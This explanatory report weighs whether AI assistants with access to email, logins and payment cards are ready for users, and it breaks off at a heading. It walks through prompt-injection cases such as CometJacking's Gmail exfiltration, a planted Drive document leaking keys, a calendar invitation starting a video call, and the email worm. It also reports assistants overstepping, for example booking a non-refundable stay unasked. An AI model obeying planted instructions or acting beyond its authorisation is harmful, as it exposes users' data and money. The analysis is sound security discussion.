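# Are AI personal assistants ready for access to users' accounts, and what reliability standard should apply?

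## What it means to give an AI assistant access to your accounts

An AI personal assistant is software that carries out tasks for one person using that person's accounts and tools. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to follow instructions in ordinary language. While a chatbot can explain how to cancel a gym membership, an assistant can log in to the gym's website and cancel it. To do this, the assistant needs delegated access, which is the user's permission to read or act in an account in their name.

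In the autumn of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and a startup called Instinct released assistants that can access users' accounts to ordinary consumers, and millions of people have since installed one. Critics think outsiders can manipulate the software too easily for anyone to trust it with personal data. Defenders think the benefits already exceed the risks. Others would widen access gradually as evidence comes in. Much of this disagreement is about what exactly a user hands over, which is easier to understand by following a single errand.

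### One errand from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find the subscriptions they no longer use and cancel them. Nicole Nguyen, a Wall Street Journal columnist, gave OpenAI's assistant a similar job and described the result in *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, published in the Hindustan Times.

The assistant first has to learn what the user pays for. The best record of that is the receipts and renewal notices in the user's inbox, so the user connects their email account. The assistant searches it, reads the results and lists the subscriptions. Deciding which ones go unused is harder because receipts don't show whether the user is using a service, so a careful assistant would stop and ask.

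The assistant then goes to the companies' websites. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of a browser when an app can do the job. A local gym is unlikely to have one. The browser runs on a computer in the cloud, so the work continues even when the user's phone is off. The assistant signs in, finds the account page, clicks past the discount offers and reaches the button that ends the subscription. Nguyen chose to click that button herself. The assistant loaded each page and notified her, and after she clicked, it finished the job. Other websites blocked her assistants before they got that far. Lufthansa's, for example, did so with human-verification checks.

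By the end, the software has responded to a ten-word request by reading private correspondence, logging in as the customer at several companies and making changes that may be awkward to reverse, for example if an old price is no longer on offer.

### Tokens, passwords and cards

A user usually connects an inbox through a consent screen run by the email provider, not the assistant's maker. The user logs in there, sees what access the assistant is requesting, and agrees or declines. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's software attaches to each later request. The assistant never receives the user's password. This process follows a standard called OAuth. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes the token as expressing consent, scope and duration. The scope is the set of actions the user has allowed, such as reading mail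 but not sending it. The provider enforces the scope, so a request outside it fails whatever the model attempts. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* names OAuth permissions as part of the foundation for ChatGPT's connected apps, which include Outlook and Google Drive.

Scopes can grant more access than a task needs, though. Permission to read mail typically covers the whole mailbox, including medical results, even when the assistant needs only the receipts. Ibrahim and Li add that an agent can come up with actions nobody listed when the scope was written, and that a token's contents stay fixed while circumstances change. They are proposing a replacement, so they have a reason to emphasize these defects, but the defects don't depend on whether the replacement is any good.

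The assistant also has its own permission settings, which people easily confuse with the token. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Switching to a stricter level, such as "Always ask", changes when ChatGPT stops for approval but does not revoke the access that the email provider granted. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

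On the many websites that offer no consent screen, the assistant signs in much as a person would. OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to any site when it launched in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it gained this ability on 25 August for Plus and Pro subscribers, who type their username and password into the site's login screen and add a security code if the site requires one. The session may stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI's newer assistant, dots, can also sign in through ChatGPT's password manager or the commercial service 1Password, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. Meta keeps logins in a separate credentials store.

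In all of these designs, the companies keep the password away from the language model. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the assistant can do after login. A signed-in session isn't limited to particular actions, so the assistant can do more or less anything on the site that the customer could, including changing the delivery address. The session itself also needs protection. A website recognises a logged-in browser by a cookie, a small file it has stored there, and according to Notebookcheck, that cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor.

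Payment is a third kind of access. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Meta's assistant, Muse, can pay through Link by Stripe, which creates a single-use card number so that the shop never gets the real one. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro can approve purchases by dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. A one-time card limits what a dishonest shop can do afterwards, but it won't stop an assistant from buying the wrong thing.

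Users may not recognise that device permissions can also give an assistant access to their accounts. Assistants installed on a phone or laptop ask for these permissions, which can let them read data from apps the user never connected to them. In tests by Reuters with the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, Meta's Muse assistant read Signal messages through Android's notification permission and through a Mac's accessibility and screenshot tools, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Apple tightened the Mac permissions in a test release on 16 November, but permissions that users had already granted stay in effect, IBTimes UK reports in *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*.

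Email deserves more care than almost any other account because other accounts rely on it to confirm who their owner is. Sites send password-reset links by email, and many also email one-time login codes. Anyone who can read the inbox can therefore often get into the owner's other accounts, such as online shopping and photo storage. A read-only token prevents an assistant from sending mail, but it still lets the assistant read these links and codes. Meta states in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox. Meta applies that rule on its side, and the token itself still allows access to those messages.

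A user can also avoid connecting the inbox. Meta now offers a dedicated email address for Muse, so people can forward Muse only the messages they choose (Bell, 2026, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*). This is clumsy for the subscription errand, because the user would have to find the receipts first.

### The assistants on offer, and what they may do by default

Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026 and extended it to the UK in November. Meta says Muse shows the user an email or purchase and waits for approval before acting. Purchases need approval every time, but for other tasks the user can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. Once someone connects an inbox, Muse can review it unprompted and flag what seems important. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically for people who keep those accounts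 together in Meta's Accounts Centre. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that a separate system decides whether to allow each proposed action, stop it or refer it to the user.

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month or more and for some business customers. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. The Indian Express reported at the launch that a dot with no assigned task may read connected apps to look for useful things to do, but cannot send messages, change anything in an app or operate the browser. The limits on assigned work are less clear. ChatGPT's standard setting for connected apps is "Allow low-risk actions", under which the software reads freely but riskier steps may need confirmation or be refused. OpenAI lists sending a message, deleting a file, changing security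 settings and buying something among the actions that can call for extra review. It states this default for ChatGPT's plugins in general, not for dots specifically. For some apps, a user can choose "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as carrying elevated risk.

OpenAI has expanded both access to dots and their features since October. On 2 December, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), it opened them to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It also added a view where users can follow and stop running tasks. The same report puts the number of plugins and services a dot can connect to at more than 10,000, compared with the roughly 4,000 apps OpenAI cited at launch. Dots will soon get email addresses too.

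Instinct works through text messages on iMessage or WhatsApp and takes new users by invitation or from a waiting list. Its agent uses a browser, as the others do, but Nguyen found no way to watch it live or take over to type in a password herself, which made her nervous. An October Hindustan Times article noted that Instinct has revealed less about its security than Meta has, though its founder, Noah Shinn, says users "should always be in control of their data". It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell how much Instinct may do before it asks the user.

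Google's Gemini Spark draws on the services where many people already keep their mail and documents. Nguyen was impressed when it gathered everything she needed for a US border pre-clearance application, but otherwise found its abilities limited. Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, can also manage an inbox. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, advises against letting it send messages without approval, which implies that users can choose to. OpenClaw, an earlier open-source program, ran on enthusiasts' own computers, and some bought a Mac Mini for the purpose. Nguyen found installing it miserable. Whoever sets up such a program also has to set its limits.

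### Prompt injection

While reading receipts for the errand, the assistant comes to a gym's newsletter whose small print asks any AI reading it to begin its next report with a limerick about rowing machines. The assistant complies and puts a limerick above the user's list of subscriptions.

This does no harm, but the assistant has followed an instruction from the gym. This is called prompt injection, in which an assistant mistakes text planted in untrusted content for an instruction and obeys it. Untrusted content is anything the assistant reads that someone other than the user could have written, which includes most of an inbox and nearly all of the web. Language models are vulnerable because the user's request and the newsletter both reach them as text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but this training does not always work. Teaching slides from UT Austin define prompt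 injection as untrusted input redirecting a model away from the task its user intended.

OpenAI describes an attack in which an email containing false information leads the assistant to look for bank statements in the user's mail and share them with the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the user's password because the assistant already has access to the mail.

### Four ways it goes wrong

An assistant can also make mistakes without an attacker manipulating it. It might cancel the storage plan that holds the family photographs because the storage company rarely sends email. Anthropic's developer documentation lists prompt injection and model error as separate causes of unintended actions. One Muse user, who had allowed it to nudge buyers unprompted, found that it had messaged "$1" to a dozen people about land worth tens of thousands. Meta attributed a similar case to a display error.

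An assistant can also exceed its instructions. It may do the work competently, but without the user's authorisation. For example, a user asks for a list of unused subscriptions and the assistant also cancels them. A Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. When a request is vague, it is hard to tell whether the assistant overstepped or simply made a mistake. OpenAI told users of an earlier agent, since retired, to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything."

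Finally, somebody may breach the provider's ordinary software, or a bug may expose what it holds. The company running the assistant keeps tokens, signed-in sessions and a memory of the user's affairs, and it would have to protect these even if the model never made a mistake. Every online service carries some of this risk, but few gather so much about one person in one place. Disconnecting the inbox doesn't remove everything, and Nguyen reminds readers that they also have to wipe the agent's memory.

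It can be impossible to tell from the outside whether an assistant has made a mistake or leaked private data. Some Meta employees received bank balances from Muse that were not their own. Meta said the model had made up many such messages, which would make them mistakes. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were made up or belonged to other people, which would make them a leak. Different kinds of failure need largely different remedies and tests. For example, an assistant that resists every planted instruction can still cancel the wrong subscription.

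### Ready for which access, for whom, compared with what

Whether AI assistants are ready depends on what access they are given. Reading a calendar is very different from paying a stranger. The main divide is whether the assistant can take irreversible actions, meaning ones that cannot be fully undone. Sending a message is a common example, since the recipient can keep it or forward it, as menow.fr's *Muse reçoit sa propre adresse mail pour agir à votre place* points out. Duration also matters, because permission for one cancellation grants much less than standing permission to manage every subscription.

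The answer also depends on whose accounts they are. An inbox of receipts calls for a different answer than a solicitor's inbox of client files, and the people who write to either inbox never agreed to let an assistant read their mail. But users whose illness or disability keeps them from this kind of paperwork may have much more to gain than someone who would save twenty minutes.

The alternative to the assistant matters at least as much, and people often leave it unstated. Users doing the errand by hand also sometimes click the wrong button or fall for fraudulent emails. Another alternative is a human helper who knows the password. For many people, the alternative is that the errand never gets done and the subscriptions charge the card for another year. A reliability standard is the rate and severity of failure below which a given kind of access is acceptable, and people have to settle all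 of this before they can set a number. For this errand, the standard would have to specify how often an assistant with access to a whole inbox and a dozen logins may cancel the wrong thing or leak a private message before the user would do better to spend an afternoon doing it alone.

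## The view that assistants are too easily manipulated to be trusted

In the blog post *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (11 November 2025), Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who teaches public policy at Harvard, wrote that AIs "are not ready to be personal assistants". He was commenting on CometJacking, an attack that researchers at the security company LayerX built against Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet has an AI agent that users can connect to their email and calendar. The researchers hid instructions in a web link. In their tests, the agent followed the instructions, collected Gmail messages and calendar invitations, and sent them to a server under the researchers' control. The attack required no password, and Perplexity's checks on outgoing data did not detect the transfer.

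### How Schneier came to this view

In 2024 Schneier asked whether anyone could trust an email assistant that outsiders can trick, but he still expected a fix. Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities* quotes his prediction that a researcher would "someday" work out how to separate data from commands.

By the following summer, Schneier sounded much less hopeful. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack by the researcher Michael Bargury, who put a document containing hidden instructions into a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, it searched the drive for the secret keys that programs use to log in to services, and leaked them. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," Schneier concluded, adding that most developers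 seemed to be pretending the problem didn't exist.

In January 2026, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan called prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" that gets worse when developers give models tools and independence. Their essay on Schneier on Security, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, also says that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. These two claims don't fit together well. The second, more cautious claim is easier to defend, and it matches Schneier's statement in November that a solution would need new fundamental science.

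Schneier's advice has also become more practical. In December 2025, his *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* proposed keeping personal data in a store that the user owns, separate from the AI system. In February 2026, he and three co-authors recommended in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security) that designers assume attackers will get instructions into the model and concentrate on limiting what happens next. In July, according to the archive of his 2026 *Essays*, he and Raghavan proposed a "Genie coefficient", a measure of the gap between what people ask an AI to do and what they mean, which would capture failures that involve no attacker.

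### The argument in steps

The argument starts with how a language model receives text. Before the assistant in the subscription errand can answer, its software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails it has found, including the gym's newsletter, into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

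Older software can keep commands separate from the text it processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so the model has no such separation.

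In training, developers mark which parts of the input come from the developer and the user, and teach the model to give those parts more weight. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, this reduces the risk of injection but does not eliminate it. A planted instruction therefore usually has less authority than a system command in a well-trained model, and Schneier and his co-authors go too far when they write that the two have the same authority. But the model has only learned a tendency to favour the user, which a persuasive enough email can overcome.

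Anyone who can write something the assistant reads can try to command it. Email addresses are rarely secret, so a stranger can send the user an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. In one demonstration that Schneier and his co-authors describe, researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. The victim only asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, but it started a video call that showed the victim to the attackers.

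In an October 2025 essay excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Schneier and Raghavan describe weaknesses in the obvious defences against manipulation. If developers put markers around untrusted text, attackers can write the markers too. If developers train the model to rank instructions by importance, attackers can claim a high rank. If developers add a second model to check the first, attackers can target both. Filters that look for known phrases do little, since attacks can be reworded endlessly. Memory adds to the problem because a summary of a contaminated conversation can carry the planted instruction forward.

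Isolation works better. A developer can process untrusted text separately, where it cannot change the assistant's instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls this effective but notes that it makes it harder for an agent to combine information from different sources. The subscription errand requires combining information, because the assistant has to use the receipts to decide which websites to visit.

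Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *An unending array of jailbreaking* that nobody can give strong guarantees about the models because nobody knows exactly how they work.

Account access makes manipulation a problem for personal assistants, because a manipulated assistant acts in its user's name. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy", because someone without its privileges has tricked it into using them. David C advises designers to assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the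 same tools.

People who hold this view conclude that access should wait. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he would love an assistant to take over his administrative work, but he doesn't trust Muse or dots with his email or bank details. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* he describes their security and privacy as "far from being ready". Lynette Owens of TrendLife, which advises households about AI, would let an agent compare prices but not use her credit card. Her position is narrower than Schneier's because it depends on what the agent can do with its access.

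### What the NCSC and OpenAI concede

The critics' claim about defences has support from people who don't want to stop the technology. David C wrote in December 2025 that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way the database attack was. He thinks designers can at best make attacks less likely or less harmful, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop them. Later that month OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI was promoting a browser agent at the time, so it had little to gain from the admission.

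They draw different conclusions from it, though. David C says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI expects to reduce the risk by finding attacks before criminals do. It trained a language model to attack its own browser agent and let the attacker test its attacks in a simulator, where it could see the agent's reasoning and revise them. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that worked. The attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers and outside reports had missed, which suggests that the method is useful but also that many other strategies may remain undiscovered. OpenAI's confidence that the risk will fall deserves more scepticism than its admission, because selling agents depends on that confidence.

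### Random faults and deliberate attackers

Companies often describe reliability with an average, such as the share of tasks an assistant completes correctly. Averages describe the risk of accidents reasonably well. If an assistant cancels the wrong subscription once in a thousand errands, someone who runs ten errands a year will probably never see it happen, and the mistakes will fall more or less at random across users.

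An attacker can keep trying different emails until one works. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of obeying a planted instruction each time it reads one. If the chances are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different versions has a 63% chance that at least one will work, and 300 versions raise that to 95%. In practice the chances aren't independent, which can make things worse. Some wordings may almost never work while others work almost every time, and an attacker who finds one of the reliable ones can send it to the millions of people who have the same assistant. Schneier and Raghavan similarly say that training is aimed at the average case, while security depends on the extreme outliers.

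Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker can adapt them. They built an email assistant on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it requests that allowed it to read mail but not to send any. It then received emails falsely implying that it already had permission to reply. A fixed set of these emails succeeded in only 0.67% of scenarios, or one in 150. The researchers then had a second language model rewrite each email after seeing how the assistant had responded, with up to 15 attempts in each of three parallel runs. These attacks succeeded against the same assistant in 96.7% of scenarios.

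The successful emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, succeeding 63.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore develop emails on one assistant and use them against another.

These figures don't predict how often Muse or dots would fail. The attacking model could read the assistant's developer instructions, which a real attacker might not have. Those instructions told the assistant to act without checking with the user, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, even a harmless acknowledgement. The models also predate the assistants that launched in the autumn. The experiment does show that a very low failure rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of how an assistant will cope with someone who keeps trying.

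Identical copies can also help the defender. Once a company discovers an attack, it can update the model for everyone at once, whereas a bank has to warn its customers one by one. The company may also notice an attacker who rewrites an email hundreds of times, and David C recommends that companies look for failed attempts. The outcome depends partly on whether the attacker or the company finds the weakness first.

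### An impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a proof that doesn't depend on the single stream of text. They think the usual account of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, misses much of the problem. In their example, someone emails to request a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether that claim is true. An assistant that ignores all such claims is safe from forged approvals but also ignores genuine ones.

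The proof compares a situation where the approval is real and the assistant should act with one where an attacker has forged the approval and the assistant should refuse. If everything the assistant can see is the same in both, including the results of any checks it can make, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then makes a mistake with probability *p* when the approval is forged and 1 − *p* when it is real. These add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. Better training can't change this, because the assistant has no information that would let it tell the two situations apart.

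The result assumes that the assistant can't distinguish the two situations, that an attacker can create the false one, and that there is a settled answer about which action is appropriate. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. It also explains that the assistant can avoid the problem by asking the user, verifying the sender cryptographically or checking an outside record, since a reliable answer would let it tell the two situations apart.

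The proof doesn't establish how often such cases occur, or that both mistakes are equally harmful. Refusing a genuine refund may cause a few days' delay, while paying a forged one may cost hundreds of pounds. A designer could decide that an assistant must never pay on an unverified claim, and accept the inconvenience. The proof also isn't specific to language models. A human secretary who received the same forged approval and couldn't check it would face the same choice. The proof is a good argument against assistants that act entirely alone, but it gives much less support to withholding access altogether.

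The paper adds to Schneier's case a reason to doubt that separating instructions from data would be enough, and its experiments support that doubt. They compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with a version specially trained to resist planted instructions. When the user had allowed only reading, the original model replied to 54% of emails containing a false claim of permission, and the specially trained version replied to 88%. The authors suspect that the training taught the model to resist obvious commands and little else. A simpler measure worked better in a separate test with no attacker, where a colleague's email mixed permitted and forbidden requests. When the user stated explicitly that outside communication needed approval, two of the three models completely stopped exceeding their permissions.

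A paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026 comes closer to Schneier's original point. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, the paper argues that nobody can make language models fully secure because of a flaw in how they identify who is instructing them. In its demonstrations, models revealed information that developers had trained them to withhold. An assistant acting against its own user is a different failure, though it may have the same cause.

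### From "cannot be ruled out" to "not ready"

The last step in the critics' argument is the weakest, because attacks can be impossible to rule out and still be rare. The critics' best examples all come from researchers or companies testing their own products. Owens says incidents are increasing and criminals are getting cleverer, but she gives no figures. People can measure how often attacks succeed, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) did so through a public contest with 41 scenarios. The small number of reported attacks so far isn't very reassuring either, because until this autumn few people had connected an assistant to accounts worth attacking.

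People also fall for tricks. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate and which haven't stopped people from using the web. Schneier and Raghavan accept that human judgement fails, sometimes dreadfully, and describe a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. People still employ secretaries to handle private correspondence, so being open to deception can't by itself make an assistant unfit to do so.

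The critics' best reply is that a trick that works on one copy of an assistant will probably work on the others, whereas someone who deceives one secretary has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. A manipulated assistant can even pass the trick on. Schneier and his co-authors recount a demonstration, known as the AI worm, in which a planted email made an email assistant copy private data and the attacker's instructions into the messages it drafted. Those messages then infected the recipients' assistants.

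A weaker reply is that assistants act quickly, without stopping to check. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a worker who senses something odd will stop and ask the boss, whereas a language model "will just make the call", and an assistant can do so while its user is asleep. But they describe this failure to stop as an engineering deficiency. Muse and ChatGPT already ask for approval before some actions, so the strength of this reply depends on how well those approvals work.

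Critics also point out that a model doesn't learn from being tricked. A person who has lost money to a fake invoice will look harder at the next one, but an assistant that has been tricked into forwarding a private message can make the same mistake tomorrow, at least until its maker retrains the model. A company that discovers the attack can apply that retraining to every copy, which no employer can do with its staff. Attacks that go unnoticed are the main difficulty, since nobody learns from them.

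The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts the burden onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can repair its agents. Sandra Matz, a psychologist at Columbia Business School, told CBS News that guilt and shame help keep people from betraying a confidence, and that an agent has neither. Her point applies more to misplaced trust than to forged emails, since a secretary who has been fooled doesn't feel guilty until afterwards.

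These replies give good reasons for holding an assistant to a higher standard than a person, but they don't establish how long a user should wait. Schneier's condition in November was new fundamental science, and nobody can predict when that will come. If David C is right that a complete fix may never come, "not ready" could mean never, and it would apply as much to an assistant that only reads a calendar as to one that pays strangers. David C's own test, whether a system can tolerate the remaining risk, gives different answers for those two assistants. Schneier's advice from February, to restrict what an agent can do once an attacker has reached it, also makes sense only if some access is acceptable before the new science exists.

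## The view that the benefits already outweigh the risks

Chris Franco, who founded the marketing firm Woodridge Growth, lets AI assistants search his Gmail. He told CBS News in October 2026 that he had asked them to put his receipts into a spreadsheet, and within ten minutes he had found a few subscriptions he wasn't using. He guesses that the job would have taken him hours by hand, if he had ever got around to it. Franco knows that the assistants can now see sensitive family matters. But he says people have given their data to advertising platforms for 20 years and got back only better ad targeting, and he thinks an assistant is a much better deal.

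Franco argues that the access he has given his assistants is worth its risks today, but he doesn't call for unlimited access. He gives his assistants strict instructions and watches what they do. He compares handing one a credit card without any rules to giving a teenager a card meant for the very rich.

### What users say they gain

The assistant could have saved Franco time or money, and it is easy to count both by mistake. If he would have cancelled the subscriptions himself, the assistant saved him hours but not much money, because they would have ended anyway. If he would never have cancelled them, it saved him the charges but no time. Franco says he would have cancelled them eventually, so the money he saved is a few months of charges. Ending three $15-a-month subscriptions four months early, for example, saves $180.

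Noah Shinn, Instinct's founder, wants everyone to have the kind of personal assistant that only executives and the wealthy could afford until now. *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports his account that some early users planned their weddings with Instinct and others saved hundreds of dollars by cancelling subscriptions. Shinn is selling the product, so he would probably choose favorable examples.

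The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, says he was probably spending more time managing his email than answering it. Now Muse, dots and Anthropic's Duet each send him a morning summary of the messages that matter. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he felt comfortable leaving it to them. He still turns down every reply they draft because he wants to know what he is telling people in his own name, and he finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

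Franco's hours are a guess, and Siegler gives no figure. A fair measurement would compare the same chores with and without an assistant, and subtract the time users spend setting it up, checking its work and undoing its mistakes. Siegler's experience with the drafts suggests that checking can use up much of the time saved.

Assistants may do more than save time for people who struggle with online forms. Someone whose sight is failing may have to either leave a benefits claim unfinished or give a relative the password, and an assistant could spare them that choice. But a person who can't easily read a form also can't easily check what the assistant typed, so the users with the most to gain may be the least able to catch its errors. Neither Franco's account nor Siegler's shows how well assistants serve these users.

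Older people, who are more likely to have such difficulties, also seem more reluctant to try. SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 65% of Baby Boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested, compared with 34% of Millennials.

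Defenders also object to the critics' standard. Matt Fredrikson, a computer engineering expert at Carnegie Mellon who founded the security company Gray Swan AI, told CBS News that hiring a human assistant carries similar risks. Employers accept those risks, but they check a new secretary's work and delegate more as they get to know the person. Fredrikson gives his own agents a fair amount of autonomy, though he monitors them with tools his company builds, which most users don't have.

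### The argument as a calculation

The defenders' reasoning amounts to an expected-value test, in which a user weighs what the assistant is worth against the average cost of what could go wrong. The user should grant access if

*V* > *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

Here *V* is what the assistant is worth to the user over a year. Each *p* is how much the assistant increases the chance of a particular kind of harm during that year, and each *L* is what that harm would cost. If a user has a 1% chance of losing money to a fraudulent email without an assistant and a 1.5% chance with one, *p* is 0.5%.

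Suppose an assistant saves someone two hours a month and they value their time at $25 an hour. That makes *V* $600 a year. If the only possible harm were a $5,000 loss, the user would break even if the yearly chance of that loss were 600 ÷ 5,000, or 12%. For a $50,000 loss, the break-even chance would be 1.2%. These numbers are only an illustration, but defenders feel confident because few people believe that connecting an inbox brings a 12% chance of losing $5,000 each year.

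The subscription price shrinks the margin. Muse is free up to a usage limit and then costs $20 or $100 a month, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. A $20 subscription reduces the yearly gain to $360 and the two break-even chances to 7.2% and 0.72%. At $100 a month, this user would lose money even if nothing went wrong.

Small mistakes matter too, because they may happen much more often than disasters. Investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks*. Three mistakes like that in a year would wipe out the $600.

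The test also depends on how much people use the assistant. If someone gives it ten errands a month, or 120 a year, it can cause a $5,000 loss on no more than one errand in 1,000 to stay under the 12% limit. For a $50,000 loss, the maximum is one in 10,000.

### What people do and what they say

Millions of people have acted as if the benefits outweigh the risks. On 21 October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts and that about 25% of them used Muse on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). The data company Sensor Tower counted more than 10 million US downloads within 40 days. Only 11 other apps had reached that number so quickly.

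Meta advertised heavily to get Muse past 10 million downloads. Sensor Tower estimates that Meta spent 39% of its October advertising budget on the app, according to Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026). But advertising can't easily explain why people keep using it. After 14 days, 23% of Muse's US users were still using it, compared with an average of 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

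Instinct says that about 40% of its users connect a credit card within three weeks, Hindustan Times reported in October. The figure is the company's own and its invited users are unusually keen, but it suggests that people become more comfortable with an assistant as they use it.

It is harder to tell how much people buy this way. Zuckerberg says shopping is the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. But Uber counted only four rides and 500 food orders from agents in the last week of October, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries, according to AJ Dellinger's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*. DoorDash's chief executive put its total at "maybe several hundred orders". Undercounting may explain some of the gap. Amazon, which blocks Muse, complained that the agent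 doesn't identify itself when it browses, so other shops may mistake its orders for a person's.

Most people are cautious when researchers ask what they would allow. For Thales' *Digital Trust Index* (2026), the polling firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 14,300 consumers in 13 countries in January and February, months before Muse or dots existed. Thirty-four percent would be happy for an "AI helper" to cancel unused subscriptions, but only 13% would let one read and answer their email. Press reports such as Playtech's *Meta și OpenAI vor ca agenții AI să-ți gestioneze viața digitală* give 7% for moving money between bank accounts and 11% for rebooking travel, but those two figures seem to be reversed in the chart in Thales' own report. A third of respondents wouldn't want an AI helper to do anything for them online.

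The email question combined reading with replying, so it would have missed someone like Siegler, who is happy for an assistant to read his email but won't let it reply. Thales also sells identity and security products, which gives it a reason to publicise mistrust. Still, other surveys found similar mistrust. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that 24% of Americans would let an agent shop and pay. IBTimes Australia's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1* reports that the investment bank Oppenheimer surveyed 1,500 US consumers around Muse's launch and found that 58% wouldn't share passwords with any AI agent and only 8% would trust Meta with them.

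The downloads and the surveys conflict less than they appear to. The United States and Canada have roughly 380 million people, so 10 million accounts is under 3% of the population, a smaller share than the 13% who told Thales they would hand over their email. Muse's early users may come from that willing minority, and many may have connected very little.

These users have decided that the benefits are worth it to them, which is evidence about the benefits they experience but much weaker evidence about the risks. People notice the time they save immediately, but they may not discover a leak for months and may never trace it to the assistant.

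Defenders can also use the adoption figures to estimate the cost of waiting. If each of the roughly 2.5 million people who use Muse on a given day gained $600 a year, a one-year delay would cost them $1.5 billion in total. But by the same calculation, those gains would offset a 12% yearly chance of each person losing $5,000, even though 300,000 people would lose that much every year and be much worse off.

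### Probabilities that users cannot know

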